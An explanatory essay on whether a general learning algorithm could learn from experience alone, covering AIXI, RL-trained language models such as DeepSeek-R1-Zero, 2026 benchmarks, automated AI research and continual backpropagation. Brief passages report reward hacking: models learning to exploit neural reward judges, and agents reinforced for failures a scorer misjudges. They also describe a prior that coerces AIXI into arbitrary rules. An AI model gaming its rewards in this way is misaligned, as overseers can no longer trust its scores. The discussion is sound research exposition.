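This argument is better than simply declaring the world to be simple, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that no available alternative would do much better than this method, which may still predict poorly. It also assumes unlimited computing. Ebtekar and colleagues see signs that modern neural networks favour simple programs, though they call this evidence preliminary.

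Their argument also distinguishes two kinds of human help. The first is built-in design, which saves computation. With unlimited computing, a learner could work out a good network design for itself, and they suggest that perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer this way. The second is facts about the world, which have to come from experience, whether the learner's own or somebody else's. Plato could not have worked out what is visible through a modern telescope, however much computing he had.

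### A bad choice of reference machine

Somebody also has to choose the reference machine on which the programs run. For prediction, this choice usually seems harmless, because any universal machine can imitate any other with an interpreter. If the interpreter is 500 bits long, switching machines adds at most 500 bits of log loss over the whole sequence. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes how theorists have therefore treated the choice as largely insignificant. But the interpreter can be very long, and Sterkenburg notes that for any given piece of data, two machines can disagree by any amount.

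The choice of machine matters much more for an agent, because its actions affect what it observes. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that an unsuitable machine can make AIXI follow almost any rule of behaviour. The paper defines a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the rule, but gives zero reward forever once the agent breaks it. The machine can be chosen so that this world has a very short program and therefore a large weight. While the agent follows the rule, this world and the normal one predict exactly the same observations, so the agent never gets evidence that breaking the rule would not end its rewards.

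Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the punishing world has a probability of 10/11. Breaking the rule is then worth at most 1/11 on average, even if it would lead to perfect rewards in the normal world, so the agent obeys if it expects more than 0.1 from obeying. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent earns a point for each bit it predicts correctly. AIXI follows a rule that gets one bit in three right, although tossing a coin would get half right.

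The choice of machine affects Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence just as badly. If the measure is defined using one machine, an AIXI built on another can score close to the lowest possible value. Any rule that a computer can follow, including doing nothing, gets a nearly perfect score under some choice of machine.

Nobody has found a good definition of a natural machine, so a defender needs more than the reply that no sensible engineer would choose a machine designed to make such threats. Leike and Hutter do agree that these machines are unnatural. If we required a short interpreter between the chosen machine and an ordinary one, somebody would still have to decide which machine is ordinary. The punishing machine in the example would also pass half of this test, since it needs only 4 extra bits to imitate the ordinary machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that averaging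 over all machines leads back to the same set of possible weightings, so somebody still has to choose one.

The tape that Ebtekar and colleagues add makes the choice of machine less important for prediction, because the learner can find better languages on it. Their theorem does not cover an agent that avoids an action because it expects a bad result. Forcing the agent to explore can overcome a bad starting point. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that does this and eventually acts well on average, whatever the machine. But it has to take actions it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous, and it may enter a trap it can't escape.

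### The reward still comes from outside

AIXI has no goals until somebody connects it to a source of reward. Hutter called the reward "credit" and treated it as part of the agent's input from its environment. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to goals that do not depend on a reward signal, but somebody still has to specify those goals.

Hutter also shared Turing's worry that rewards carry too little information. He thought an agent could in principle learn chess from a reward for winning, but far too slowly to be practical. He recommended showing it example games, from which AIXI could work out the legal and sensible moves before receiving much reward. AlphaZero later learned chess without such examples, but it had the rules and could play millions of games against itself. An agent with one life and no simulator would gain much more from a teacher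 than AlphaZero would, even if it reasoned perfectly.

### What AIXI settles

The clearest answer AIXI provides to the three questions about a turn-the-crank algorithm is on whether one is possible in principle. With unlimited computing power, a single procedure can learn from one stream of experience, without prepared data or separate training for each task. It needs a suitable reference machine and a reward, and its success isn't guaranteed in a world with traps.

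It is harder to say whether somebody could write the algorithm down. Hutter's formula for AIXI fits on one line, but in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) he describes AIXI as more a theory or definition than an algorithm. AIXItl is an algorithm, but it can consider only a limited set of agents.

Neither version makes it more likely that such a learner could run with a feasible amount of computation. AIXI has to consider every computable world, including worlds far bigger than any computer inside them. Sutton thinks a real agent is always smaller than its world. The program that Veness and colleagues could run needed separate settings for each small game.

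### What people supplied

| Input | AIXI | Agent of Veness and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Any computable world, with actions and observations that people define | Simulations of eight small problems and *Pac-Man* |
| Reward | A signal from outside | Points for each game, such as −100 for opening the tiger's door |
| Built-in structure and knowledge | The reference machine, the weights and the rule for planning | A restricted set of possible worlds, and tree search |
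| Prepared data | None | None |
| Tuning or intervention | None during its life, but people choose how far it looks ahead | Memory, look-ahead and random exploration set for each game |

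## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

AIXI can start with almost no knowledge because it has unlimited computing power. Companies that build language models have to limit how much computing they use, so their models first learn to predict trillions of words, most of which people wrote, and only then learn from the results of their own attempts.

### Pretraining in place of evolution

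Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution". A foal inherits a brain that already works, but a new neural network starts with random settings, which give trial and error very little to build on. This is the cold start problem. Suppose a random network has to answer a maths question in writing, and picks each word from a vocabulary of 100,000. If a correct answer needs ten particular words in a row, the chance of writing it is 1 in 10^50. The network would almost never earn a reward, so it would have almost nothing to learn from. In pretraining, the network learns from every word of every document, because it guesses the word, sees the right one and adjusts.

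DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a sense of how much more information pretraining provides than rewards do. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes its training. The model began as a network with 671 billion adjustable numbers that had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During reinforcement learning, it wrote about 5.3 million answers and received a mark of right or wrong for each. Each mark provides at most one bit of information, so the rewards provided at most one bit for every 126,000 adjustable numbers. If the network learned even one bit from each token in pretraining, then pretraining provided nearly three million times as much information as the rewards.

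AlphaGo Zero started from random play and learned from 4.9 million games, about as many as the answers DeepSeek-R1-Zero sampled in training. But its search produced improved move probabilities for every position, so the network had much more to learn from than the result of each game. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had no such search, so it depended far more on what it had already learned in pretraining.

However, evolution and pretraining provide different things. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, recounts Patel's objection that evolution has to compress everything into DNA, and so comes closer to finding a learning algorithm than to storing knowledge. The difference in size supports this objection, since the network behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero takes up 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, nearly 900 times the capacity of the human genome.

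Karpathy agreed that the compression was remarkable, but replied that the industry is trying to build useful things, not animals. In an interview quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Karpathy describes language models as ghosts or spirits, because they come from imitating people and what people have put on the Internet. He thinks more reinforcement learning could gradually make them more like animals, but they could also stay as different from animals as planes are from birds and still be extremely useful.

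### A head start or a trap?

Sutton rejects this head start. He told Patel that starting with human knowledge "has always turned out to be bad" in practice, because researchers get stuck relying on it and more scalable methods overtake them.

Patel pointed out that language models trained with rewards had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and asked why the same approach couldn't work elsewhere. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case. A mathematician works out the consequences of known assumptions, much as a chess program does with known rules, but an agent in the physical world has to learn the consequences of its actions.

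Shortly after the interview, Patel defended starting with imitation more fully in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. He borrowed a comparison between human text and fossil fuels from Ilya Sutskever, another founder of OpenAI. Fossil fuels will run out, but nobody could have gone straight from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels without them. Patel argued that models likewise need human text before rewards can teach them to write proofs or programs. He added that AlphaGo was superhuman even though it began with human games, so the human data can't have done much harm.

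He also argues that imitation is a form of reinforcement learning in which each attempt lasts for one token. The model guesses the next token and gets a reward based on how well it predicted the real one. But the learner gets much less information from hearing that a guess was wrong than from seeing the right answer. If it has 100,000 possible words, hearing that its guess was wrong eliminates only one of them, whereas a model in pretraining sees the right word and can eliminate the other 99,999. Sutton objects that the guess changes nothing in the world.

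The two men disagree less than they seem to. Patel expects that somebody will eventually find a general method that needs no initial knowledge, and that it will probably outperform everything before it, but he doubts that it will come first. If he is right, language models are a practical route to a turn-the-crank algorithm and are not evidence that none can exist. They would be an example of one only if their later training can be done without people.

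### DeepSeek-R1-Zero: marks for right answers

Companies usually train a language model to copy worked solutions before they give it rewards. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) skipped this stage when they trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which they describe in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Like Sutton, they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

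Guo and colleagues gave the model questions with answers that a program could check. In mathematics, the model earned a point if its final answer matched the reference answer. For programming problems, the computer ran the model's code on a set of tests. The model also received a reward for putting its reasoning and its answer between the required markers, but nobody scored the content of the reasoning. The researchers avoided using a neural network as the judge because they had seen models learn to exploit such judges in long training runs.

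For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and training compared each answer's reward r with the others:

A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Training makes the tokens of an answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 point each. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets A ≈ 1.73 and each wrong one gets A ≈ −0.58. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from their correctness.

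Pretraining matters here because it enables the model to produce some correct answers before reinforcement learning begins. At that stage, the model answered 15.6% of the questions correctly on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. At that rate, 16 attempts at a question would include at least one correct answer about 93% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 77.9%. Its score rose to 86.7% when it answered each question 16 times and gave its most common answer. Both scores are well above the average for human competitors.

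The model also began to write much longer answers, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches. At one point in training, it suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often when it reconsidered a step. Nobody had rewarded this directly, but the pretraining data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, which probably included examples of people doing the same. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this exposure let the model produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement could then select the good ones. Some web pages in the data also contained answers by OpenAI's models, so the model may have learned indirectly from other companies' training.

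DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was hard to read, so DeepSeek then built a product, DeepSeek-R1, by adding human-style examples and several more stages of training. DeepSeek-R1 followed instructions much better, scoring 83.3% on one test against DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 46.6%. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero remained better at graduate-level science questions, with 75.8% against 71.5%, and at a Chinese mathematics competition, with 88.1% against 78.8%. These two results give some support to Sutton's suspicion of human examples, though the models differed in too many ways for the cause to be certain.

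Guo and colleagues conclude that the model's potential was already present after pretraining, and that unlocking it took hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing power. They admit that such checks are hard to write for other tasks, such as judging an essay. They trained DeepSeek-R1 with neural reward models for only a few hundred steps, because longer training risked teaching it to earn high rewards without giving better answers.

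### Absolute Zero and SIMA 2: models that set their own tasks

People collected the questions used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues tried to do without such questions by having one language model invent programming exercises and solve them.

In the three types of exercise, the model predicts a program's output, finds an input that produces a given output, or writes a program that fits several examples. A Python interpreter runs the code and checks the answer. The model receives one reward for solving an exercise and another for inventing one of suitable difficulty. If it solves an exercise in 2 out of 8 attempts, the reward for inventing it is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. The reward for inventing an exercise that it always or never solves is zero. This formula makes the exercises harder as the model improves, just as AlphaZero's opponent became harder to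 beat as AlphaZero improved.

The process started from a single program that returns whatever it receives. A model with seven billion adjustable numbers raised its average score on coding and mathematics tests from about 40% to 50% without practising on any questions from people. Its final score was slightly higher than those of similar models that had practised on tens of thousands of selected problems. Its mathematics improved the most, although it had practised only on code.

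The "zero" in the name refers to the data for this last stage. The starting model was a version of Qwen2.5-Coder, which Alibaba had pretrained on trillions of tokens of text and code. It could already write Python and solve some competition problems. Zhao and colleagues also supplied the three types of exercise and an exact way to check answers, which exists for programs but not for most activities.

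DeepMind's SIMA 2 agent can practise without an exact test of success. It sees video games as images and plays them with a virtual keyboard and mouse. In a game new to the agent, one Gemini model suggests tasks and another scores recordings of the agent's attempts. *SIMA 2* (2025) reports that the agent acquired new skills by learning from its own scored attempts. It also practised in photorealistic worlds that a further model, Genie 3, generated on demand.

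The SIMA team points out that reinforcement learning researchers had long avoided the questions of which goals an agent should pursue and how it can tell whether it is making progress. Atari's designers had settled both before any program played their games. In SIMA 2, Gemini sets the goals and evaluates progress, using what it learned from human text and images about what one might do in a Viking village and what success would look like.

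DeepMind describes this as learning new skills "from scratch", but the agent was a Gemini model. Before it practised alone, it had learned from a large collection of recorded play, mostly by people, in ten other games and simulations. The team considers this background an advantage, because earlier agents that did start from scratch usually failed outside the settings they had trained in. DeepSeek's experience with neural judges also suggests a risk that if Gemini scores a failed attempt as a success, the agent will learn to repeat the failure.

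### Does reinforcement add abilities?

Guo and colleagues say that reinforcement unlocked potential that pretraining had created. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) tested a stronger version of this idea in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They let models attempt the same question many times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. If a model has a probability p of solving a question at each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

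pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Before reinforcement learning, a model taking a hypothetical two-question test solves the easy question 30% of the time and the hard one 2% of the time. Afterwards, it solves the easy one 95% of the time and the hard one never. With one attempt per question, its average score rises from 16% to 47.5%. With 256 attempts per question, the original model almost always solves both at least once, while the trained model solves only the easy one and scores 50%.

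Yue and colleagues tested models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. With one attempt per problem, the trained models solved more problems than the original models, but with dozens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then solved more. Reinforcement learning had apparently made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, while making their solutions somewhat less varied. Learning to copy a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, expanded the range of problems a model could solve.

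The original models may have gotten some answers right by luck. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand and found correct solutions to hard problems. But when Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) counted only answers with correct reasoning, as judged by another model, the trained models kept their advantage even with many attempts.

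Other researchers questioned whether the training had lasted long enough. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some puzzles that the original model never solved, however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the original model had been weakest.

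Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) looked for new abilities more directly. They taught a model a set of invented operations on strings of letters, then rewarded it for working out the result of two operations in a row. The model then handled longer combinations than it had practised. Training it to copy correct solutions to the same problems did not have this effect. Combining familiar skills in new ways is a modest kind of novelty, but much human invention works the same way.

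The test also makes "adding abilities" hard to define, because almost any model gives every possible answer some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts even an untrained network would solve everything. AlphaZero's random starting network could, in principle, have produced a brilliant game by chance, but nobody concludes that its training added nothing. A learner in the world needs to succeed within the number of attempts it has, which is often only one.

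The experiments show that reinforcement learning works best on tasks close to what a model can already do. Pretraining sets a language model's initial abilities, and reinforcement learning can extend them somewhat. Nobody has shown how far it can extend them, or whether repeating it could ever make the human text used in pretraining irrelevant.

### Unfamiliar games and long projects

Mathematics and programming are poor tests of learning from experience because pretraining covers them well. A model that improves at a familiar task may only be recalling something from pretraining. Three tests from 2026 therefore put models in situations where they have to find out what to do.

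In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released *ARC-AGI-3*, a set of small games played on a coloured grid without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with people. People can solve every game. At the release, the best language model scored 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the foundation's standard software. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. Language models can therefore now learn unfamiliar games, though how well they do depends heavily on the software built around them.

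*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) has 20 games whose hidden rules are new or contradict common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to a promotion and hard work does not. The games use text instead of images, so poor vision cannot explain a failure. Each model played each game for five rounds, or ten if the game was difficult, and could use what it had recorded in earlier rounds. In half of the games, the characters or layout changed from round to round while the main rule stayed the same.

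| Player | Average peak score | Average over all rounds | Gain from early to late rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |
| Best human | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Top five humans | 75.1 | 47.1 | +17.1 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that the best human players reached a higher peak than any model, but only the very best did. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the average peak of the top three people, which was 79.1, and had a higher average over all rounds than the best human group. The comparison also favours people, because Li and colleagues selected these players by their peak scores. However, the best human group improved more steeply from round to round than any model, and people tried a wider range of strategies and repeated themselves less.

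Sutton told Patel that language models are never surprised and change nothing when something unexpected happens. The stronger models' behaviour in these games contradicts him, at least on the surface. They formed ideas about the hidden rules, tested them, and revised them when an observation didn't fit. Weaker models looked more like his description. In a game where the player has to find out which dishes a king will eat, GPT-5 Mini kept choosing dishes by their position on the menu and ignored the king's reactions.

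Even good models often failed to use what they had learned. One worked out how to match guests to safe rooms in a haunted inn, but didn't plan ahead and left a later guest without a safe room. Others stopped looking for better strategies once they found one that partly worked.

Real work lasts longer than these games. In *EdgeBench* (2026), ByteDance's Seed laboratory gave five models 134 projects in areas such as scientific research, software, finance and formal mathematics. The models had at least 12 hours for each project. They could run their own experiments at any time and submit work to a hidden judge. The projects would take a human expert 57 hours on average, though this doesn't show how well an expert would score after 12 hours.

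Individual runs were irregular, with long plateaus and sudden breakthroughs, but the average over all projects followed a smooth curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

S(t) is the best score reached by time t, S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time to reach half the ceiling, and β sets how steeply the score rises. If the ceiling is 60 points, t_mid is 2 hours and β is 1, the model reaches 30 points after 2 hours, about 51 after 12 and about 55 after 24, so the second 12 hours add only about 4 points. The researchers could accurately predict the last hours of the 12-hour curves from the first six and a half hours.

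ByteDance found that one continuous run did better than several fresh starts, so the models were using what had happened earlier. The curve of best scores alone would not show this, because it can never fall and would rise even if a model's attempts were unrelated. The exact formula for the curve is less certain, since other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well. ByteDance also estimates that models' speed of learning has been doubling about every three months, though this estimate is based on models released over less than a year.

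### Notes and weights

In all three tests, the models learned within their context, the text and images a model can take into account when it produces the next token. Their weights, the adjustable numbers in the neural network, did not change. A model that reads "stealing the lunch led to a promotion" acts differently afterwards, but it loses that lesson if somebody deletes the notes.

Li and colleagues show that the learning depended completely on such notes. When Claude Opus 5 started each round without any record of the earlier ones, its score fell by 5.1 points from early to late rounds. When it could read the full record, its score rose by 11.4 points. With software that let it decide when to consult its files and run calculations, its score rose by 21.3 points.

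A model learns within its context in the sense that experience changes its later behaviour. Patel observes that nobody designed this ability, which appeared because pretraining rewards a model for using everything earlier in a long document. This improves Karpathy's comparison with evolution, because pretraining can also act as an outer loop that produces a learner, which then adapts within one run.

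But the context is too small to hold the full record of a working life. In ByteDance's tests, most models could hold between 200,000 and 256,000 tokens before the software had to compress their history, and a larger window helped them retain more. Compression can also turn a single failure into a mistaken rule. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, one system failed once and noted that it should avoid a whole group of combinations, one of which would have worked. Several methods that summarised experience did worse than keeping the full record, which lets a model go back to the evidence.

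Changing the weights would remove this limit. Javed told Sequoia Capital that he has no objection to any amount of pretraining, and that the problem is that the model stops learning once people use it. The obvious remedy is to keep training the network on everything it observes. Patel's researcher friends told him that the simplest way to do this works badly. Javed says that updating a model on one example at a time damages what it has already learned. Cursor, a company that makes programming software, reduces the damage by collecting data from many users and updating its model in batches. Javed objects that a person who wants to teach a model something specific then has to compete with 100,000 others.

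*Echo* (Dong, Liang et al., 2026) describes a similar system for suggesting code to programmers at Tencent Cloud. It records what the model proposed and what the programmer eventually left in the file, then trains the model to produce the programmer's version directly. Programmers accepted 25.7% of suggestions before this training and 35.7% after it. The weights changed through real-world experience, but that experience consisted of people correcting the model's mistakes, which provided the kind of target that Sutton says squirrels never get.

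### If the engineers went on holiday

Every system here also depended on engineers, who chose the data, wrote the rewards and decided when to stop. Some people hope that language models can escape the limits of human text by learning from synthetic, or computer-generated, data. Javed asked Sequoia Capital who would generate it if all the engineers at OpenAI, Anthropic and similar companies went on vacation. He gave the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat. To make suitable synthetic data, a company would first need experts who understood how such a drone should work, but a drone could learn from its own flights without them.

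One possible answer is that the models could do the engineers' work. Laboratories have begun to measure how close the models are to doing this. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude had written over 80% of the code the company adopted in May. In September it estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the estimate.

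OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This too is the company's own judgement. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed a person to step in, and people still set the research priorities. OpenAI wants a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

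We can't predict from these figures what would happen during Javed's vacation, because models could do most of the work and still be unable to continue alone. If models did 90% of the research but only people could notice that a reward had started to reinforce the wrong behavior, training might go wrong soon after the people left.

If models chose the data, wrote the rewards, repaired failed runs and trained their successors, the whole system would be automatic. It would resemble Turing's plan for a child machine, with a program in place of the experimenter. But it would not be a single, clean algorithm, because it would include everything the engineers used to do. It also would not have learned from experience alone, because the models doing the engineers' work would have acquired their judgement from human text.

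Whether this sidesteps Karpathy's question depends on what the automated engineers produce. If they only make better data and rewards for the next language model, the work is still needed, even though humans no longer do it. If they discover a simple program that starts with random settings and learns about the world without their help, the answer is yes, even though a machine found the program. Patel expects something like the second outcome if language models reach human-level intelligence first, since he thinks the successors they build will almost certainly follow Sutton's vision.

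An intermediate possibility is that automated engineers could run real experiments, such as flying Javed's drone, and correct their judgement when the results differed from their predictions. The process would start from human text but rely on it less and less. As a whole, it would learn from experience, much as evolution and a squirrel's lifetime do together. But somebody would have to show that it kept improving in areas where people had written nothing useful, and a laboratory can't show that with figures for how much of its existing work is automated.

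### What people supplied

| Input | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Absolute Zero | SIMA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Written questions with answers that a program can check | A Python interpreter and three types of exercise | Video games, research simulations and worlds from another model |
| Reward | Rules for correct answers and the required format | Rules for correct answers and for exercises of suitable difficulty | Scores from a Gemini model |
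| Built-in structure and knowledge | The network design, the learning rule and everything learned in pretraining | The same kinds of input, from a model specialised in code | The same kinds of input, from Gemini, and a virtual keyboard and mouse |
| Prepared data | 14.8 trillion tokens, and tens of thousands of questions with answers | Trillions of tokens, but no questions for the last stage | Gemini's pretraining data and recordings of human play |
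| Tuning or intervention | Engineers doubled the maximum length of answers after 8,200 of 10,400 steps, and scores jumped | Training settings, and limits on what the model's programs could do | A mixture of game data and other data, chosen to preserve Gemini's other skills |

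## Three current plans for agents that learn by themselves

Language models need human text to start with and engineers to manage their training. Three groups have published plans for agents that would need much less of both. Sutton and Javed want an agent that learns from one unbroken stream of experience in the real world. Silver wants agents that discover knowledge by trial and error, starting in simulations. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik want a controller to take over the engineers' work, and a process like evolution to design that controller. Nobody has demonstrated a complete agent based on any of these plans, so the evidence comes from tests of separate parts.

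### Oak Lab and the big world hypothesis

In July 2026, Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, game developer John Carmack's AI company, to found a small laboratory called Oak Lab, as BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reported. The lab's long-term goal, according to The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture*, is an agent with a trillion adjustable numbers that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

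The two founders gave their reasons in *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview with Sequoia Capital. They start from what they call the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is always far more complex than any agent in it. The world includes other agents, and two equally complex agents can't each hold a complete model of the other. Every agent therefore has to use rough approximations. Sutton concludes that an agent must keep learning so that its approximations suit the part of the world it is in now.

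This argument applies even if the world never changes. Suppose a small robot can store only one number, its prediction of the temperature. It alternates between 100 steps in a valley where the temperature is always 20 degrees and 100 steps on a mountain where it is always 0. A fixed prediction of 10 is wrong by 10 degrees at every step, and no other fixed prediction does better on average. A robot that moves its prediction halfway towards each new reading is wrong by 20 degrees when it arrives on the mountain, then by 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, an average of about 0.4 degrees over the 100 steps. A robot with a larger memory could store both temperatures and stop learning, but Sutton and Javed think that no real agent will ever have enough memory for its whole world.

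Sutton, Anna Koop and Silver found a similar effect in 2007 in Go on a five-by-five board. A program with a simple value function played better when it kept adjusting that function to the current position than when it used fixed values it had learned earlier.

The hypothesis is a good reason for an agent to keep learning, but it doesn't show that the agent could begin with very little. A bigger world also makes a head start more useful, because there is more to learn.

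### The Alberta Plan and OaK

In the Alberta Plan (2022), Sutton, Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski divide the work into twelve steps. The early steps cover learning to predict, first with features that people provide and then with features that the network finds. A feature is anything the agent computes about its situation, such as whether a door is open. The middle steps cover choosing actions and planning one action at a time, and the later steps add skills that last longer than one action. The plan does not allow a special training period, so the agent senses, acts, learns and plans in the same way at every moment of its life.

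The eleventh step is an architecture called OaK ("options and knowledge"). An option is a skill that consists of a rule for acting and a rule for when to stop. OaK runs a cycle that produces new skills without a person specifying which ones would be useful.

Imagine a robot that delivers post in an office. It earns points for deliveries, loses 0.1 points for each step, and loses 5 points if it drives through a spill. The cycle begins when the agent combines its existing features into new ones and keeps those that help it predict or act. Say that one of these features, φ, is 1 when the robot is at the lift and 0 elsewhere. The agent then sets itself a subproblem, which is to reach a situation where φ is high. It looks for the behaviour that maximises

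R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k + V(S_k) + κ · φ(S_k)

where the R terms are the ordinary rewards along the way, V(S_k) is the value of the situation where the skill ends, and κ sets the size of the bonus for achieving the feature.

Suppose V is 4 at the lift and κ is 2. A short route takes three steps through a spill and totals −0.3 − 5 + 4 + 2 = 0.7. A ten-step detour avoids the spill and totals −1 + 4 + 2 = 5, so the robot learns the detour. If the subproblem had rewarded only a quick arrival, the robot would have learned a skill it should hardly ever use.

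Once the robot has the skill, it learns a model of the skill's result, for example "if I go to the lift, I will be there and will have lost about 1 point". It can then plan with "go to the lift" as a single step, without imagining each turn of its wheels. Planning improves its value function and shows which features and skills were useful. The robot drops the others, builds further features from the best ones, and repeats the cycle.

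OaK is Sutton and Javed's attempt to fix a weakness Javed saw in existing world models, which is that they do not discover their own units for planning. The same design is meant to work in every world, but it is more complex than Turing's notebook because it needs separate methods for inventing features, setting subproblems, learning skills, learning models, planning and discarding what doesn't help. When Sutton and colleagues introduced subproblems of this kind, they chose the features by hand and tested the method in small grids of rooms. Nobody has shown that the full cycle can start from raw images and build up useful skills by itself.

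A poor feature would lead to a pointless subproblem, then to a useless skill and model, so the cycle depends on finding good features and discarding bad ones. It also requires a network that can keep learning for as long as the agent runs. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that this early step may be the most important of the twelve, because it "unlocks everything else".

### Networks that stop learning

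Ordinary neural networks lose their ability to learn if they train on new material for long enough. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. It differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned before, as if a person forgot their French while learning Spanish.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, measured the effect in image recognition and reinforcement learning in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). For their main test, they formed pairs from 1,000 categories of photographs. A network first learned to tell, say, cats from houses, then stop signs from school buses, and so on through thousands of tasks. For each task, it saw 1,200 training images 250 times, and the researchers tested it on 200 new ones. The tasks did not get harder on average, so a falling score meant the network was learning less well.

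With good settings, a standard network classified up to 88% of the images correctly in the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers and can learn only simple distinctions. With some settings, it did worse than the linear network. Changing the step size (the size of each adjustment to the weights), the network's design or the training method affected when the decline began but seldom prevented it.

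In a second experiment, the network had to recognise a growing number of categories, from 5 up to 100. Adding categories makes the task harder for any network, so Dohare and colleagues compared this one with networks trained from scratch at each stage. Earlier learning helped at first, but after 40 categories it became a handicap, and by the end the network's accuracy was 5% lower than that of a network trained from scratch.

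The decline was most severe in reinforcement learning. A simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, had to walk forwards quickly while the researchers changed the friction of the floor every two million steps. PPO, the standard method that DreamerV3 outperformed, did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. Even when the friction never changed, PPO improved for only about three million steps before its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. A learner's own behaviour changes what it experiences, so its network can deteriorate even when its environment stays the same.

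In the failing networks, many units had become almost inactive, and others duplicated their neighbours. The weights had often grown large too, which makes them harder to change. A new network starts with a wide variety of random units from which training can select useful ones, but long training uses up this variety.

### Continual backpropagation

Networks normally learn by backpropagation, which calculates how each weight contributed to an error and adjusts it to reduce the error. Dohare and colleagues added a way to replace units that contribute little. Their algorithm, continual backpropagation, does the following after each training example or small batch:

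1. It adjusts all the weights by ordinary backpropagation.
2. It adds 1 to the age of each hidden unit and updates the unit's utility, u, according to the rule u ← 0.99u + 0.01 · |h| · Σ|w|. Here h is the unit's output, and the sum adds up the sizes of the weights that carry this output to the next layer.
3. It counts the units in each layer that have reached a minimum age, multiplies this number by a small replacement rate, and adds the result to a running total.
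4. When the total exceeds 1, it picks the least useful of these mature units, gives it new random incoming weights, and sets its outgoing weights, age and utility to 0. It then subtracts 1 from the total.

Suppose one unit has an output of 2 and outgoing weights of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2. It contributes 2 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 2. Another has an output of 0.1 and weights of 0.4, 0.1 and −0.1, so it contributes 0.06. If the two keep contributing at these levels, the algorithm will replace the second unit before the first.

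The outgoing weights start at 0 so that the new unit doesn't disturb what the rest of the network has learned. This also gives the new unit a utility of 0, so the algorithm would replace it immediately if there were no minimum age. Replacements are rare. In the experiment with 100 categories, the last hidden layer had 512 units and the replacement rate was 0.00001, so the algorithm replaced one of them about every 200 updates.

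Continual backpropagation is a small evolutionary process inside the network. Units vary at random and are selected by usefulness, while backpropagation improves the ones that survive. In the main experiments, the network kept its ability to learn over 5,000 pairs of photographs and did better than with any of the alternatives. In the test with 100 categories, it lost no plasticity and ended with 76% of its answers correct. The simulated ant kept improving for all 50 million steps when the floor's friction was constant, and largely recovered after each change when the friction varied.

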